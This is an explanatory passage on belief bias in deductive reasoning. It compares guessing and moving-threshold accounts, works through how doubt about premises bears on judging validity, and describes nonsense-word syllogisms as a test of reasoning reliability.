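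| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing when unsure | 92% | 68% | 32% | 8% |
| Moving a threshold | 93% | 69% | 69% | 31% |

With guessing, belief makes a difference of 24 points for both valid and invalid arguments. With a moving threshold, it makes a difference of 24 points for valid arguments and 38 for invalid ones, even though the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments stays the same. Evans, Barston and Pollard's finding that belief matters more for invalid arguments therefore does not by itself show that belief changes the reasoning. An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by also asking people how confident they are, which shows how their answers would change at other thresholds.

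Another explanation of belief bias is that people reasonably take their doubts about the premises into account. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises are together. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that penguins can fly must therefore give the premises "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" a joint probability of at most 1%, and the first is clearly false. They are right to reject the conclusion as untrue, but it still follows from the premises, so some belief bias may come from people judging whether a conclusion is true when they were asked whether it follows.

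Beliefs about an argument's conclusion can also be useful evidence about validity for someone who sometimes misjudges an argument's form. Suppose a reader judges an argument to be valid, is right about this 80% of the time, and is 90% sure the premises are true. The conclusion then turns out to be plainly false. The probability of a false conclusion was at most 10% if the argument is valid and, suppose, 50% if it is invalid. The odds that the argument is valid fall from 4:1 to at most 0.8:1, so the reader should now think it more likely to be invalid.

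If this second kind of doubt causes belief bias, the bias should be strong when people trust the premises and weak when they don't. A reader who is only 50% sure of the premises should find a false conclusion no more surprising from an invalid argument than from a valid one, so the conclusion shouldn't change their judgement of validity. Response bias, a general reluctance to accept unbelievable conclusions, would produce belief bias in people whether or not they trust the premises.

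Neither kind of doubt justifies the error if the reader is told to assume the premises and can check the form reliably. Researchers can measure that reliability with arguments built from invented words, in statements such as "all zibs are quogs", because nobody has beliefs about zibs. A person or model that judges nearly all such arguments correctly has little reason to use the plausibility of the conclusion as evidence. If it still rejects the valid argument about flying penguins, uncertainty about the form is a weak explanation, and response bias or a misunderstanding of the question becomes more likely.
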